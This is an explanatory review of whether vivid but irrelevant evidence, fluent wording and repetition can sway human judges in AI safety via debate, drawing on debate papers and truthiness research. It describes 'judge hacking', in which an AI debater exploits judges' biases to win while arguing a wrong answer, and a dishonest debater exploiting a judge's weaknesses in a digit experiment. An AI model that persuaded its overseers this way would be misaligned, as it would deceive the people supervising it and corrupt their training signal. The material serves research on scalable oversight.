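# Can vivid but irrelevant evidence sway human judges in AI debates?

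## What a human judge does in an AI debate, and what counts as irrelevant evidence

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person but sometimes another AI model, decides which answer is correct. Developers can then use the verdicts in training, rewarding the winning system so that it argues that way more often. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for questions that are too hard for a person to judge unaided.

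Debate depends on what persuades the judge. Psychologists have found that people believe some claims more readily when they see a related photograph, even one that proves nothing, and that easy or repeated wording can have a similar effect. A debater who could sway a judge this way could win without being right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use the term "judge hacking" for AI systems exploiting the biases of the people or models that judge them.

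### Why supervisors need help

Developers already use human judgement to train AI assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the assistant to produce responses that this model scores highly. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, point out that annotators' preferences can depend on a response's length or persuasiveness instead of its accuracy. Training on those preferences can favour answers that please annotators without being more correct.

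Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgements at every stage of the process, from choosing the training data to auditing the finished system. One bottleneck they list is "expertise-limited verification", where the supervisor does not know enough to check the work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its research agenda *Cognitive Science* (2025), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell by reading it whether it will run. These judges can only reward code that looks right. The general problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, is how to reward the behaviour people want when they cannot efficiently judge it themselves.

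Plain advice from an AI model may not be enough to help people catch the model's errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, put 3,957 questions from safety-relevant tasks, such as spotting an unsafe plan, to 416 raters. Committees of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of the questions and a Claude Sonnet model on 65.3%. The researchers had picked tasks on which models still made many mistakes, so 65.3% does not show how accurate AI is in general. People and the model often erred on different questions, so each should have been able to correct some of the other's errors. But when raters saw three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale, the committees were right on only 20.6% of the questions that the model got wrong on its own, compared with 36.7% unaided. Shi and colleagues do not present the drop as a proven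 causal effect, but it is what one would expect if people who take a model's advice also adopt its errors.

Debate adds a second system with an incentive to expose those errors.

### One debate, from question to reward

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) describe a debate protocol step by step in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their main experiments used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, as stand-ins for future AI systems.

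1. The judge receives a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, one of them correct. The debaters can read the story and the judge cannot.
2. Chance decides which debater defends which answer. The judge writes down a starting probability for each.
3. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's, and after that they take turns. A turn may run to 750 characters, of which 250 may be verbatim quotations from the story. The software highlights these in yellow, so the judge knows they are genuine. The judge can ask questions, and revises the probabilities each round.
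4. The judge ends the debate when another round no longer seems worth the small penalty it costs. The probabilities at that moment are the verdict.
5. Each debater scores log₂(*p*), where *p* is the final probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer.

A debater scores −0.51 if the judge's final probability for their answer is 70%, and −0.15 if it is 90%. The score doesn't depend on why the judge's probability changed, so a decisive quotation and a charming but empty remark earn the same if they shift it by the same amount.

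Carro and colleagues ran a version in which both AI debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debate had three turns of at most 100 words each. The debaters wrote simultaneously, because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues let the two agents choose their own answers, even the same one, so that neither has to lie. In these experiments, the researchers instead assign one debater the wrong answer so that they can count how often the honest side wins.

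In real training, the score would become a reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models this way, with an AI model as judge, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict their verdicts. A good predictor would presumably reproduce the judges' weaknesses too. Irving and colleagues also note that the finished system can state its answer without debating. Its answers would then show whatever habits the judges had rewarded, and users would have no opponent to point them out.

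Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single consultant. Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time and told the judge that the consultant might be arguing for either answer. The judge could still ask questions, and the consultant's length limits were double those of a debater, so that a round contained as much argument and quotation as a round of debate. They describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one person faces one expert whose word is not reliable. Ordinary RLHF does not instruct a model to mislead, and a real assistant may well be right more than half the time. Consultancy isolates the effect of having no opponent, which leaves only the judge to notice when the consultant's evidence is irrelevant.

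### The assumption that lies are easier to refute than to defend

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In their example, two agents debate where to go on vacation, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The Alaska agent objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the judge switches to Alaska. The Bali agent answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge has to weigh only one narrow point at each step. A debater wins by refuting any one of the opponent's arguments, so a liar has to defend all of them.

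The theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory, which models the judge as an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. If one system offers an answer *x* and *H* checks it, the pair can settle questions of the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts", which make up the class NP. If an opponent replies with *y*, the condition becomes "there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts". With polynomially many alternating moves, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The theorem requires optimal debaters and a judge that checks the final step correctly. A person whose answer to "does this follow?" changes with the picture beside the text does not meet the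 requirement for the judge.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with an AI judge and images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. The judge saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. It was right 88.9% of the time after a debate, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. When the dishonest debater did win, it was often by passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, which was particularly easy. The judge's mistakes on random pixels had shown much less of a pattern. By searching for winning moves, the dishonest debater had found this judge's weaknesses, even though neither debater could lie about a pixel.

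The 2018 paper treats whether human judges are good enough as an empirical question. Irving and Askell (2019) take up that question in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They think debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies, so a biased judge who adjusts when someone points out the bias will reach better answers with debate than without it, while one who is glad to hear the bias confirmed will reach worse ones. The strongest debater against the second kind of judge "might be quite malicious". They suspect that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, though they call this only an intuition and say the threshold may vary by question.

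Irving and Askell proposed testing people on questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not. The debaters have to be skilled. If the liars in an experiment lose because they are unpractised at lying, the result is little evidence about an AI system that has trained to win. Irving and Askell also asked whether people judge calm, factual debates better than emotional ones. The 2018 paper had already described how emotion might interfere. A debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, the opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading, and the judge still believes the convincing one.

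Some disputes may never narrow to a point that a judge can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming. Experts could disagree about this even after the larger task has been broken into parts. How often this happens in alignment research is an open question. When it does happen, the honest debater has no decisive fact to show the judge, and the way the arguments are presented probably has more influence.

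### Probative and nonprobative evidence

Evidence is probative when it gives a reason to think a claim true or false, and nonprobative when it relates to the claim but gives no such reason. *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2012) paired a photograph of macadamia nuts with the claim that they are in the same evolutionary family as peaches. The claim is false, since macadamias belong to the protea family and peaches to the rose family, but the photograph would look the same if it were true. Evidence *E* should change a judge's mind only if P(*E* | claim true) differs from P(*E* | claim false). These probabilities are equal for the photograph, so it should not change the judge's odds.

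Newman and colleagues (2015) report in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* that people more often judged the claim "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family ..." to be true when it came with a picture of a bowl of the nuts. Psychologists call this the truthiness effect. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) note that clearly unrelated photographs do not produce it. Whether a picture counts as evidence depends on the question, and the same picture that is irrelevant to the nuts' evolutionary family would be good evidence that they are round.

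Suppose two AI systems debate the macadamia claim. The one defending it could show the judge the bowl of nuts, which is a decorative image. It could polish its wording to make its case easy to read. Psychologists call the ease with which people read, hear or picture a message its processing fluency. Difficult wording can also impress a judge, so the debater could use jargon, which Liu and colleagues define as technical vocabulary that "adds no substantive information or reasoning". It could add emotional detail, such as a story about a family that lost its macadamia orchard to a fire. It could also state facts that do not bear on the question, such as that macadamia trees are native to Australia.

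A rule against lying doesn't stop debaters from presenting true but irrelevant evidence. In one experiment, Newman and colleagues wrote accurate descriptions of little-known celebrities, such as "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium" for the New Zealand politician John Key. Some participants saw a description beside the claim that the person was alive, and others saw it beside the claim that the person was dead. The descriptions made both claims seem truer. Similarly, Michael and colleagues' yellow highlighting guarantees that a quotation is genuine, but the judge must still work out whether it is relevant.

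Vividness is how concrete, pictorial or emotional a message is, and it varies independently of how much the message proves. A close-up of a macadamia flower next to a peach blossom would be vivid and also useful evidence to a botanist, so a judge who ignored everything vivid would reject some good arguments.

Style can also be evidence. AISI observes that laypeople can judge whether to trust an expert from the tone, confidence or crispness of a message, and asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. Among people, such cues have some basis, because speaking fluently about a subject usually takes some knowledge of it. But if an AI system can write an equally polished case for either answer, polish is as likely on the false side as on the true one, so it doesn't help the judge choose between them.

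### Discrimination and response bias

A judge can accept more claims after seeing photographs without becoming worse at telling true claims from false ones. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, separates the judge's ability to discriminate from the judge's response bias. It assumes that each claim feels true to the judge to some degree, and that these feelings form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for true claims and one for false. Discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. The judge says "true" whenever the feeling exceeds a cutoff. Response bias is measured by the criterion *c*, which is the cutoff's distance from the midpoint between the curves. A *c* of zero is neutral, and a negative *c* means a general readiness to say "true". The judge accepts a share Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*) of true claims and Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*) of false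 ones, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Newman and colleagues measured the effect of their photographs as a fall in *c*, and analysed *d′* separately.

AI judges have response biases as well. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that accepting a wrong answer, rather than rejecting a right one, accounted for at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of 20 experimental conditions. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports shifts in criterion and in discrimination separately for 14 models. These models accepted 36–39% of the answers they had labelled "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was attached, but only 10% when the added text did not support the answer.

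The table gives an example of a judge with a *d′* of 1 and a neutral criterion who sees equal numbers of true and false claims. In this example, decorating a claim moves the criterion by 0.2 towards "true", a value chosen for illustration.

| Claims with decoration | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| All | 76% | 38% | 69% |
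| Only the false ones | 69% | 38% | 65% |
| Only the true ones | 76% | 31% | 72% |

When every claim has a photograph, the judge accepts more true claims and more false ones. These effects nearly cancel, so accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point. When only the false claims have photographs, the judge accepts more false claims but no more true ones, so nothing offsets the extra mistakes. An experiment that assigns photographs at random can therefore find a clear truthiness effect with hardly any loss of accuracy. That result would not show what happens when a debater with a false answer chooses the photographs.

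A debate judge also compares two answers instead of ruling on one, so a general readiness to say "true" cannot lead the judge to accept both. In the same model, if the judge's impressions of the two answers vary independently, the judge picks the correct side with probability Φ(*d′*/√2), which is 76% when neither side uses decoration or both use it equally. If only the dishonest side uses it, and its answer seems truer by the same 0.2, the probability falls to 71%.

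## How decorative images raise belief in a claim

The example above moved the judge's criterion by 0.2, which is enough to make a judge who is purely guessing say "true" 58% of the time instead of 50%. Psychologists have measured shifts nearly that large when they put a decorative photograph beside a trivia claim. None of these experiments involved AI debaters, and in nearly all of them nobody was there to object that the picture was irrelevant.

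### Celebrities judged "alive" and "dead"

In 2012 Newman and colleagues showed 92 students in New Zealand the names of 80 celebrities, half of them little known. Half of the names appeared with a photograph of the celebrity at work, such as John Key at a podium with microphones and a flag. One group judged the claim "This famous person is alive" true or false, and another group judged "This famous person is dead". Students had three seconds for each name. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 48 students in Canada and new names.

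The students were more likely to answer "true" when there was a photograph. Newman and colleagues do not report the percentages of "true" answers, but after excluding the variance explained by other factors, the photographs accounted for 5% of the remaining variance in the first experiment and 19% in the second. The effect was reliable for the little-known names but not for the better-known ones, although the difference in effect between the two sets of names was significant only in Canada.

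The photographs showed people who were alive at the time, so they might count as weak evidence for "alive". If students had used them only that way, "true" answers to the "dead" claim would have fallen. If the photographs had also made students more likely to say "true" to either claim, the "alive" group would still have shifted further towards "true" than the "dead" group. Newman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' shifts in either experiment, though groups this small could have missed a modest one. That leaves a general push towards answering "true", which is a response bias. No student judged both claims, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a debater on either side of the question could have used the same photograph.

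A third experiment, with 54 Canadian students, tested the written descriptions mentioned earlier. Half of the students saw photographs beside some of the names, and the other half saw short lists of details taken from the photographs. The two formats had about the same effect, which accounted for 17% of the variance when they were combined. People's trust in photographs as records of real events therefore can't fully explain the effect, and a text-only debate is not protected from it.

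The fourth experiment tested seventy students on general-knowledge claims such as "Turtles are deaf". Some claims were easy, meaning that people usually get them right at least 80% of the time, and others were hard, meaning that people perform at about chance. The photographs accounted for 9% of the variance, and their effect was reliable only for the hard claims. The students leaned towards "true" even without photographs, and leaned further with them. This counts against a possibility that the celebrity experiments alone had left open, that photographs merely bring cautious people back to a neutral criterion.

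Cardwell, Henkel and colleagues (2016), in *Nonprobative photos rapidly lead people to believe claims*, also measured accuracy. They had 89 students pretend to feed some unfamiliar animals, such as the shoebill, by putting a bean in a bowl, and to take food from others by removing one. Shortly afterwards, the students judged the claim "I gave food to this animal" for each animal's name. They accepted 51% of the true claims and 47% of the false ones when the name appeared alone, and 57% and 54% when a photograph of the animal appeared with it. The students could barely tell true claims from false ones with or without a photograph (*d′* of about 0.1). As in the earlier example, the photographs added about as many wrong answers as right ones.

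A related photograph can make false claims seem slightly more believable. In one of the experiments that Newman and colleagues published in 2015, 65 British students rated 87 false claims from 1 (definitely false) to 9 (definitely true). The average rating was 5.06 without a photograph and 5.25 with a related one. Because there were no true claims to offset it, this small increase made the ratings less accurate overall.

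### Why a picture can make a claim feel true

Newman and colleagues start from two habits that earlier research had described. People briefly take a claim as true in order to understand it, and they look for support more readily than for objections. Someone who has never heard of John Key has nothing to look for, but a photograph lets them work out that he is probably a politician, guess from the flag that he comes from Australia or New Zealand, and picture him giving a speech. None of these ideas bears on whether he is alive, but they come easily, and people tend to take that ease as a sign that a claim is familiar or true.

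Some evidence supports each step. Cardwell and colleagues asked 34 people how easily they could bring to mind information related to each animal, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 1.54 for a name alone and 3.01 for a name with a photograph. For the last step, Newman and colleagues cite an experiment by Whittlesea, in which people tried to recognise words they had recently studied. They more often thought they had studied "boat" when it completed the sentence "The stormy seas tossed the boat" than when it completed "He saved up his money and bought a boat". The first sentence makes "boat" easier to anticipate but contains no information about whether it was on the list of studied words.

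People may also deliberately search a photograph for details that fit the claim. One participant in a pilot study by Newman and colleagues accepted that macadamias and peaches are relatives because the nuts "kind of look like peaches". The researchers use "pseudoevidence" for whatever people draw from the picture, whether a feeling of ease or a bad inference, and think that both may operate. The two might call for different replies in a debate, because an opponent can more easily correct a judge who thinks that macadamias look like peaches than one to whom the claim simply feels right.

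The main rival explanation is that people treat the photograph as weak evidence. Photographs usually record real events and, like memories of real events, are full of detail. People also expect speakers to be relevant, so they may assume that a photograph must support the claim. This assumption is strongest when the audience trusts the speaker. Participants generally trust an experimenter, whereas a debate judge knows that one of the debaters may be defending a wrong answer. If this explanation were correct, photographs might have less effect in a debate than in the laboratory.

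In *When photos backfire*, Zhang, Newman and Schwarz separated the two explanations by using comparisons such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than roses". Earlier work suggests that people think first about the item named first, here shrimp, and then compare it with the other. A photograph of shrimp should therefore make the claim easier to process, and a photograph of roses should make it harder. If people instead treat photographs as evidence, either photograph should increase belief in the claim.

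Two experiments with 1,200 online participants in total produced these rates of "true" answers:

| Experiment and commodities | Photo of the first-named | No photo | Photo of the second-named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, hard to picture | 61.5% | 52.6% | 49.7% |
| First, easy to picture | 54.0% | 53.6% | 45.8% |
| Second, hard to picture | 58.0% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| Second, easy to picture | 53.8% | 52.3% | 47.0% |

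A photograph of the first-named commodity raised belief in the claim when that commodity was hard to picture without one. When the commodities were easy to picture, the same photograph barely raised belief, and a photograph of the other commodity lowered it by 5 to 8 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues' results count heavily against the simple idea that people treat any related photograph as support. A defender of the evidence account could argue that a photograph makes a commodity seem important, and so more likely to have risen in price. Zhang and colleagues reply that this would not explain why the effects depended on how easy the commodities were to picture. The results also suggest that decoration can backfire, so a debater arguing that Alaska is cheaper than Bali might weaken the case by showing a photograph of Bali.

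When researchers asked participants directly, few mentioned evidence. Of 68 students who had judged claims about commodity prices, 52% said the photographs had helped them understand what the commodity was, and another 10% said the photographs had helped them imagine it. Only 10% said the photographs had made the claim more credible. People do not always explain their own judgements well, so these answers support the ease account less strongly than the comparison experiments do.

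### Good news gains more than bad news

Those 68 students took part in experiments by Newman, Azad and colleagues (2016), reported in *Evidence that photos promote rosiness for claims about the future*. Some participants judged whether commodities such as manganese and thyme would rise in price over the coming weeks or months, and others judged whether they would fall. In an experiment with 184 people, photographs raised the share of "true" answers by 8 percentage points for claims that prices would rise and by 0.2 points for claims that they would fall. Another experiment added claims about whether the participant would make a profit or a loss. Photographs raised belief in the positive claims by 11 points and lowered belief in the negative ones by 3.

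Newman and colleagues attribute this to people's optimism about the future and to the pleasant feeling of easy thinking, which may suit a favourable claim better than an unfavourable one. The feeding experiments fit the second explanation. Photographs made people more likely to believe that they had given food to an animal, but not that they had taken food from it. Photographs also favoured belief in "I gave healthy food to this animal" over "I gave unhealthy food to this animal".

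The price claims may also reflect two effects, as the "alive" and "dead" claims may. Pooling two experiments that compared future with past prices, Newman and colleagues found that photographs raised belief by 10 points for future rises and 1 point for future falls. Those figures would result if a general readiness to say "true" added 5.5 points to both, and a belief that the pictured commodity will gain value added 4.5 points for rises and subtracted 4.5 for falls. The researchers reject the idea that photographs suggest value, partly because belief in price falls did not drop, but the general readiness to say "true" could have hidden such a drop. However, the effect for past prices was nearly the same in both directions, at 7 and 6 points, which the value explanation does not easily account for.

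Photographs helped one answer more than its opposite. If the same happened in a debate about whether a plan will work, a picture of the plan in operation would help the debater defending it more than a similar picture would help the critic.

### The effect depends on contrast

Newman and colleagues found a surprising limit on the effect in eight experiments reported in 2015. In the first three, each of 628 online participants saw some trivia claims with related photographs, some with unrelated ones and some with none. Related photographs made participants more inclined to answer "true", shifting their response criterion by 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23). Unrelated photographs, such as a lizard beside a claim about thermometers, made no difference.

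In two later experiments, each person saw only one kind of photograph, related or unrelated, and some claims had no photograph. Related photographs again raised belief, by 0.17, and unrelated ones now lowered it by 0.10. In the final two experiments, 602 people saw either a related photograph with every claim, an unrelated one with every claim, or no photographs. The truthiness effect disappeared, with an estimate for related photographs of −0.02 and an interval from −0.11 to 0.07. Comparisons between separate groups are less precise than comparisons within the same people, but this interval excludes an effect as large as the earlier 0.16.

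The researchers prefer the explanation that people notice how easy a claim feels only when it differs from what they expect. A claim with a photograph feels easy next to one without, but if every claim has a photograph, people come to expect that ease. The researchers also allow that photographs may attract more attention as a possible clue when only some claims have them. Under either explanation, it would matter whether one debater or both use pictures. If only one does, the judge sees claims with and without pictures in the same debate, but if both illustrate every turn, the pictures may have little effect. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI debaters.

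A picture may still influence a verdict after it has been removed. In *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (Fenn, Newman and colleagues, 2013), people judged trivia claims, half of them shown with photographs, and judged the same claims again 48 hours later without any photographs. They were still more likely to judge a claim true if it had originally come with a photograph, and the effect had not shrunk.

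### How large the effect is, and for whom

*The Photo-Truthiness Effect*, a master's thesis by King-Nyberg (2025), provides the most extensive recent evidence, with six experiments and about 1,750 participants. All six were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans in advance. Some participants judged trivia claims while looking at photographs. Others read the claims, half of them with photographs, then did an unrelated task before judging the claims without the photographs. King-Nyberg expected the photographs to raise belief more after the delay, because people would be less aware of them and so less likely to discount them.

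Across five of the six experiments pooled, photographs raised belief by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, both while they were in view and after a delay. In the last experiment, the share of "true" answers rose from 54% to 58% with the photograph in view and from 71% to 76% after the delay. Both rates were higher after the delay because participants had read the claims twice, which raises belief by itself. None of the experiments showed a significantly larger photograph effect after the delay. In a model that combined the five experiments and allowed for differences between claims, the effect was larger after the delay, and the difference was significant but modest.

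The fifth experiment found no significant effect, even in the ordinary condition with the photograph in view. King-Nyberg attributes this to chance, since a sample of 138 in that condition had less than a 70% probability of detecting an effect of the usual size. No formal meta-analysis exists, but King-Nyberg reviewed earlier studies and found a typical effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. King-Nyberg warns that unpublished studies that found no effect may have inflated this figure.

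The effect varied a lot between claims. Of the 56 claims, 12 seemed less true with the photograph in view than without it, including the claim that a sea urchin's mouth is on its top. King-Nyberg suggests that people may notice something in a picture that does not seem to fit the claim, and look harder. Leaving out the five claims with the largest reversals raised the average effect from 0.21 to 0.28 standard deviations. A debater who could choose which claims to illustrate might therefore get a larger effect than these averages, but choosing well would take some work, because the size of the effect for a given claim was only weakly consistent between experiments.

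The effect was also smaller when people took longer to answer. In King-Nyberg's model, the probability of a "true" answer is 73% with a photograph and 67% without one after two seconds, 63% and 59% after five seconds, and 56% and 54% after ten. This is encouraging for debate, where a judge reads several rounds of argument before deciding. But it is only a correlation, because nobody assigned people to answer quickly or slowly. A slow answer may reflect a difficult claim, a careful person or a distraction at home.

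Photographs have less effect on people who know something about the subject, as with the better-known celebrities and the easy trivia. Cardwell and colleagues found the same pattern with familiar animals. It may also help explain why photographs did not increase "true" answers in *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*. Bogart, Loftus and colleagues added photographs to a standard memory experiment, in which misleading information about an event distorts what people later report, and the misinformation had its usual strong effect. Perhaps the participants relied on what they remembered, or thought they remembered, and so relied less on any feeling the photographs gave them. A debate judge can rely on the debaters' arguments, which may similarly reduce a photograph's influence. The risk is greatest when the judge cannot follow the arguments, and those are also the cases where developers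 most want debate to help.

### Brain images

For several years, the brain scan was the best-known example of a persuasive picture. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) gave 156 students three short articles about invented neuroscience studies. One article's argument was that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing maths both activate the temporal lobe. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture. They rated the scientific reasoning highest in the article with the brain image, although the image only repeated information in the text.

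A second experiment, with 128 students, compared the brain image with an equally complex coloured map of brain activity. The brain image again did better, but the result was significant only in a one-sided test. In the third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article on using brain scans to detect lies. Those who saw it with a brain image agreed more with its conclusion. The effects in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations.

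McCabe and Castel presented these as small to medium effects. Others made stronger claims, and one author in a medical journal wrote that brain images "can be extremely misleading". In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) tried to build on the finding but could not reproduce it. (This is the psychologist Robert Michael, not the Michael of the debate experiments.) They then repeated McCabe and Castel's third experiment, which had produced the largest effect, ten times with 1,971 people. Combining their data with the original data, they estimated that the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14. The original difference had been 0.26 points.

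The replications also tested whether criticism of an article changes the image's effect. Half of McCabe and Castel's students had read an additional paragraph in which a researcher disputed that brain scans could detect lies in the real world. When Michael and colleagues reanalysed the original data, the image had a larger effect on these students (0.56 standard deviations) than on the others (0.31). That difference, if real, would be a problem for debate, which relies on criticism. Michael and colleagues therefore included the criticism in five of their ten experiments, and found no sign that the image's effect varied between experiments by more than chance. However, the critic disputed the article's conclusion and not the picture, so these results are weak evidence about what happens when an opponent tells the judge to ignore a picture.

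Michael and colleagues offer a possible reason why a photograph of a thermometer would raise belief in a claim when a brain scan does not. They suggest that a scan means little more than an ink blot to someone who does not know where the frontal lobes are. It does not help them picture a lie detector at work, so it creates no feeling of ease. They also point out that the article was already full of neuroscience, which may have persuaded readers before they looked at the image. Hook, who reviewed the evidence with Farah, similarly told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that neuroscience may have special persuasive power, but "this is not necessarily a property ..."

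The design of the replications may matter too. In all ten, each person read a single article, with or without the image, and the trivia experiments found no effect of photographs when each person saw claims only with them or only without them. McCabe and Castel's first two experiments had students compare several articles, and Michael and colleagues did not repeat those. The replications are therefore good evidence that a brain image does almost nothing for an article read by itself, but weaker evidence about a judge who compares an illustrated case with an unillustrated one.

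### Images made by AI

All the photographs in the truthiness experiments showed real things. An AI debater could also generate images, including one that seems to prove its claim. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment on AI-generated images beside false headlines. People believed the headlines more when the image looked realistic, and when it appeared to give strong evidence for them.

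A rule against lying would cover a generated image that appears to show an event that never happened, because the image is fabricated evidence, but it would not cover a decorative generated picture of a bowl of macadamia nuts. Unlike with ordinary photographs, a debater could produce hundreds of such pictures for a single claim and use whichever one worked best. In the published experiments, researchers chose the pictures in advance, usually one for each claim, so the average effects may understate what a debater could achieve by searching. But judges who know that a picture is AI-generated may trust it less than they would a photograph.

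## How easy, repeated or technical wording raises belief

The language-model debates described so far took place in text, so the debaters could not add photographs, but they could choose how to word a claim and how often to repeat it. Psychologists have measured how such choices change belief when the evidence stays the same, and repetition has a larger effect than photographs do.

### Clear print and clear sound

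In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999), 229 students judged 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Some were in blue or red, which stood out from the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students called statements true more often when they were easy to read. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, but the colours had nothing to do with geography and the students had not seen the statements earlier in the experiment. Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), in *Processing of veracity cues*, report that students accepted the harder-to-read statements at about the rate expected from guessing and the easier ones more often. As with photographs, this is a response bias, because the increase occurred whether or not the statements were true.

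People can also learn to treat ease of processing as a sign that a statement is false. Antes and colleagues describe an experiment by Unkelbach in which participants first practised on statements that were mostly false when they were easy to read, and then tended to call easy-to-read statements false. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found this association harder to teach when repetition, rather than print colour, made the statements easy to process. Feedback might therefore teach debate judges to distrust clear print, but it would probably be less effective against a debater who keeps repeating a claim.

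Sound quality matters in a similar way. Newman and Schwarz (2018), in *Good Sound, Good Research*, played people recordings of scientists' talks and radio interviews. When the audio was poor, listeners thought less of both the research and the researcher, although the words were the same. But *From AI labels to trust* reports no significant effect of video quality on trust in an experiment with AI-generated instructional videos. Viewers may have relied on the AI label instead, or both versions may have been easy enough to follow.

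### Repetition

People tend to believe a statement more if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements and later judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. They rate the repeated statements as truer. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, combined 70 studies and found a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations, roughly twice the usual effect of photographs. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, gathered 182 studies with 31,184 participants.

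Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, cite evidence that repetition raises belief much more when researchers don't tell participants beforehand how many of the statements are true. Debate judges expect some false claims, so the smaller estimates from studies that do tell participants are probably the better guide for them.

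Repeatedly mentioning a subject may not be enough to make claims about it more believable. In *The evasive truth*, Sasaki, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) showed 72 people in Japan the topics of some trivia statements, ten times each, before asking them to rate the full statements. People rated those statements no truer than others, even in the group that could see the topics clearly. Some earlier experiments had found that repeating the topic alone did have an effect, so the question remains open. Sasaki and colleagues also note that most research on the illusory truth effect comes from Western universities, and that the effect may be weaker in Japan.

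Hearing a claim first can also make its denial less believable. In their last experiment, Nadarevic and colleagues showed people headlines that contradicted ones they had seen earlier. People rated these headlines as less true than entirely new ones. A debater who states a claim first might therefore make the opponent's denial feel less true before the judge has considered it. But the headlines in the experiment were unsupported, whereas an opponent in a debate can give reasons for the denial.

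### One feeling of ease

As with photographs, the main explanation for these results is that people take ease as a sign of truth. *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) lists five things people consider when judging a claim: whether it fits what they already know, whether it is coherent, whether there is evidence for it, whether other people believe it and whether its source is credible. They can examine each carefully or go by how easily the claim comes to mind. For example, widely accepted claims are usually familiar, so a familiar claim seems widely accepted, even to a listener who has only heard one person repeat it.

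The explanation covers such different cases because people do not feel separate kinds of ease. Reber, Fazendeiro and Winkielman (2002), in *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences*, argue that the speed of different mental steps combines into a single experience. Someone who finds a sentence easy may not know whether the ease comes from its print, its familiarity or its logic, and may think the logic is good when only the print is clear.

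Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, describe ease of reading as relative to whatever else a person has been reading. The effect of photographs also depends on contrast. In an experiment by Dechêne and colleagues, repetition raised belief only when people judged repeated and new statements together. Repetition would therefore probably help a debater most when the opponent does not repeat claims.

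If people use ease as a clue to truth, its effect should shrink when they can attribute the feeling of ease to something else. Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021), in *Is it all about the feeling?*, falsely told some participants that images flashed too briefly to see might be changing their mood. Repetition had less effect on these participants than on others.

That result also raises the possibility that mood causes the effect. Easy thinking is mildly pleasant, and people may take the pleasant feeling as a sign of truth. Stump and colleagues tested this in another experiment, in which 97 students judged statements ten minutes and one week after first seeing some of them. A happy, sad or neutral face appeared for 17 milliseconds before each judgement. Sad faces weakened the repetition effect, but only after a week. In an earlier experiment by Koch and Forgas, film clips put people in a happy,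 sad or neutral mood before they judged statements in clear or faint print. Clear print raised belief in the neutral group but not in the sad one. The effect also seems to have been weaker in the happy group than in the neutral one, which suggests that good feelings are not the whole explanation.

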